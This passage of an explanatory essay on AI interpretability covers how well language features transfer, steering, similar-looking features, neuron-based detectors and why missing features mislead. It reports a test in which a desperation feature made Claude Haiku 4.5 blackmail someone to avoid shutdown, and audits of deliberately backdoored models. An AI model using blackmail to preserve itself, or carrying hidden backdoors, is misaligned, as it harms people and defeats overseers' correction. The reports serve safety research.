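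The researchers then applied the features chosen in English to the other languages. The features transferred well to Russian and French but much less well to Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Features chosen separately in each language also overlapped most among European languages, and more in the middle layers than in the earliest or latest ones. The Qwen Team attributes the weaker transfer to linguistic distance, though annotators may also judge toxicity differently across languages. Script alone can't explain the pattern, because Russian is written in Cyrillic. A shortage of training text can't explain it either, at least for Chinese, since a Chinese company's model was presumably trained on plenty of Chinese text.

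The larger model transferred better, and many of the results are good enough for a first draft of a multilingual detector, but they don't justify relying on an English-derived detector in Amharic without testing it in that language.

### Predicting what a change will do

The evidence is strongest for language features. A researcher who finds a French feature can usually expect that removing its direction will damage the model's predictions more on French text than on other text, and that strengthening it will often make the model write French. In an example from the Qwen Team, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and a Chinese feature was among the most active on that answer. This alone explains little, because a Chinese feature will be active on Chinese text whatever caused the model to write it. But when the researchers suppressed the feature during generation, the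 Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained. In another example, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese changed a modern Chinese story into a literary style. Both cases were chosen as examples, so they don't show how often such interventions work.

Predictions get harder when several features look alike. In May 2026, Anthropic described two transcoder features that both fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned green as a hexadecimal colour code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

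They found the difference by looking at which later features each one feeds into. To see whether this helps in general, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one in each group changed the model's answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
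|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, Claude barely did better than chance. The researchers chose groups of features that are easy to confuse, so this isn't the error rate for a typical feature. Few other features resemble a French feature, for example. But an auditor looking for the cause of a bad decision will often have to tell such similar features apart.

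Anthropic researchers found several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 that appeared to concern desperation. They strengthened each one in a test scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, and only one made the model resort to blackmail. The later features linked to that one suggested acting on desperation, while those linked to the others suggested describing it.

Knowing what a feature does also doesn't make it the best way to change a model. In tests by Wu and colleagues, prompting and further training were both better than steering with an autoencoder feature at getting a concept into the model's answers.

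### Neurons as detectors and auditing aids

If most neurons are readable, as some researchers now argue, an inspector might not need an autoencoder for these jobs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried working without one in open models. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron contributes to the output. The method needs no labelled examples or newly trained components.

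The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with the directions that the neurons write worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons may therefore be most useful where nobody has labels yet, which is also where the case for autoencoder features is strongest.

Neurons have another advantage for auditing a model after further training. Each neuron in the altered model has a counterpart in the original, so an auditor can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap did this with models deliberately given hidden faults, such as a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger), and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods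 they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

None of this would have helped the search for an Arabic neuron. That search failed at the step of choosing neurons by their top passages, and an agent reading the same passages faster would have found the same single Arabic example. Choosing neurons this way would have a better chance of working in the Pythia models, which do have a French neuron.

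### Accounting for the whole computation

Even in the one-layer model, the Arabic feature's logit weights cover only the end of the computation. They don't show how attention and the MLP layer's input weights turn a series of byte tokens into an active Arabic feature, and the autoencoder's reconstruction is also incomplete. Explanations of larger models are even less complete. Anthropic's trace of how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds an antonym is among the most complete for language features, but it leaves out most of the computation.

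Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote that the mechanisms behind language models' abilities were mostly unknown. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. The change suggests that the team no longer expects a full account in time for its most pressing uses, though it doesn't show that such an account is impossible.

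### Why languages and encodings are easy cases

Few other concepts combine all the advantages that languages offer for studying features. Bricken and colleagues used Unicode to score text for Arabic script without consulting the model. Later researchers used translated sentences to change the language while keeping the meaning fixed, and could use a language identifier to check whether steering had worked. Languages are also common, seldom overlap and affect almost every token.

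No rule about characters can label deception, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a joke or an honest mistake, depending on what the speaker takes to be true. To label a model's statement as deceptive, a researcher needs some idea of what the model internally represents as true, which is what the feature was meant to reveal. Researchers can instead instruct a model to lie and record its activity, but a detector trained on those recordings may learn to recognise the instruction. Sharkey and colleagues warn more generally that probes need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and that they detect correlations, not necessarily causes.

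The difference matters most when a label is nearly right. Neuronpedia's labels are sometimes wrong about whether a feature responds to base64 text or to mentions of base64, but a reader can check by looking at the characters. A "deception" feature could similarly respond to stories about liars, accusations of lying, or the model's own deceptive statements. The researchers had to steer the model to find out whether the desperation features were involved in discussing desperation or in acting on it.

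The Arabic feature had a correlation of only 0.74 with Arabic script, which an outside check can identify almost perfectly. For concepts without such a check, a feature may fit just as badly or worse, and the researcher has no comparable measure of the fit.

### What a missing feature means

An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and training favours those that lower its loss most on average. If a possible feature would be active on a share *p* of the training tokens and lower the loss by an amount *g* on each of them, its total benefit is roughly

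$$\text{benefit} \approx p \times g$$

A feature for a language that makes up one token in 100,000 would have to bring a hundred times the gain per token to match the total gain from a feature active on one token in 1,000. Rare languages may therefore share a vague feature, or have none, even if the model handles them well. This is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data, where nearly all the true directions that the autoencoders recovered were among the most common.

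Clean features can be hard to find even for common languages. English dominates the text used to train both the models and most of their autoencoders, yet several studies struggled to find a clean English feature. It would obviously be wrong to conclude that the models do not represent English, but the same mistake about Amharic would be much harder to spot.

Suppose an autoencoder finds a clean feature for 60% of the languages that a model represents. If there is a 50% chance that the model represents a particular language, failing to find a feature for it lowers that probability only to 29%. If the autoencoder found features for 90% of the languages, the probability would fall to 9%. Nobody knows the real rate for languages or for deception.

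If a search finds no feature for a language, a researcher can train a probe on the model's raw activity. If the probe works, the activity contains the information, although the model may not use it. For a language with its own script, the probe should also do better than one trained on a model with random weights, because the tokens alone can reveal the script. The researcher can also train an autoencoder on text rich in the missing language, though multilingual training has had mixed results so far.

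The same caution applies when a feature exists but is inactive. The living-room feature did not activate on the French phrase, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed any mention of a living room in French text.
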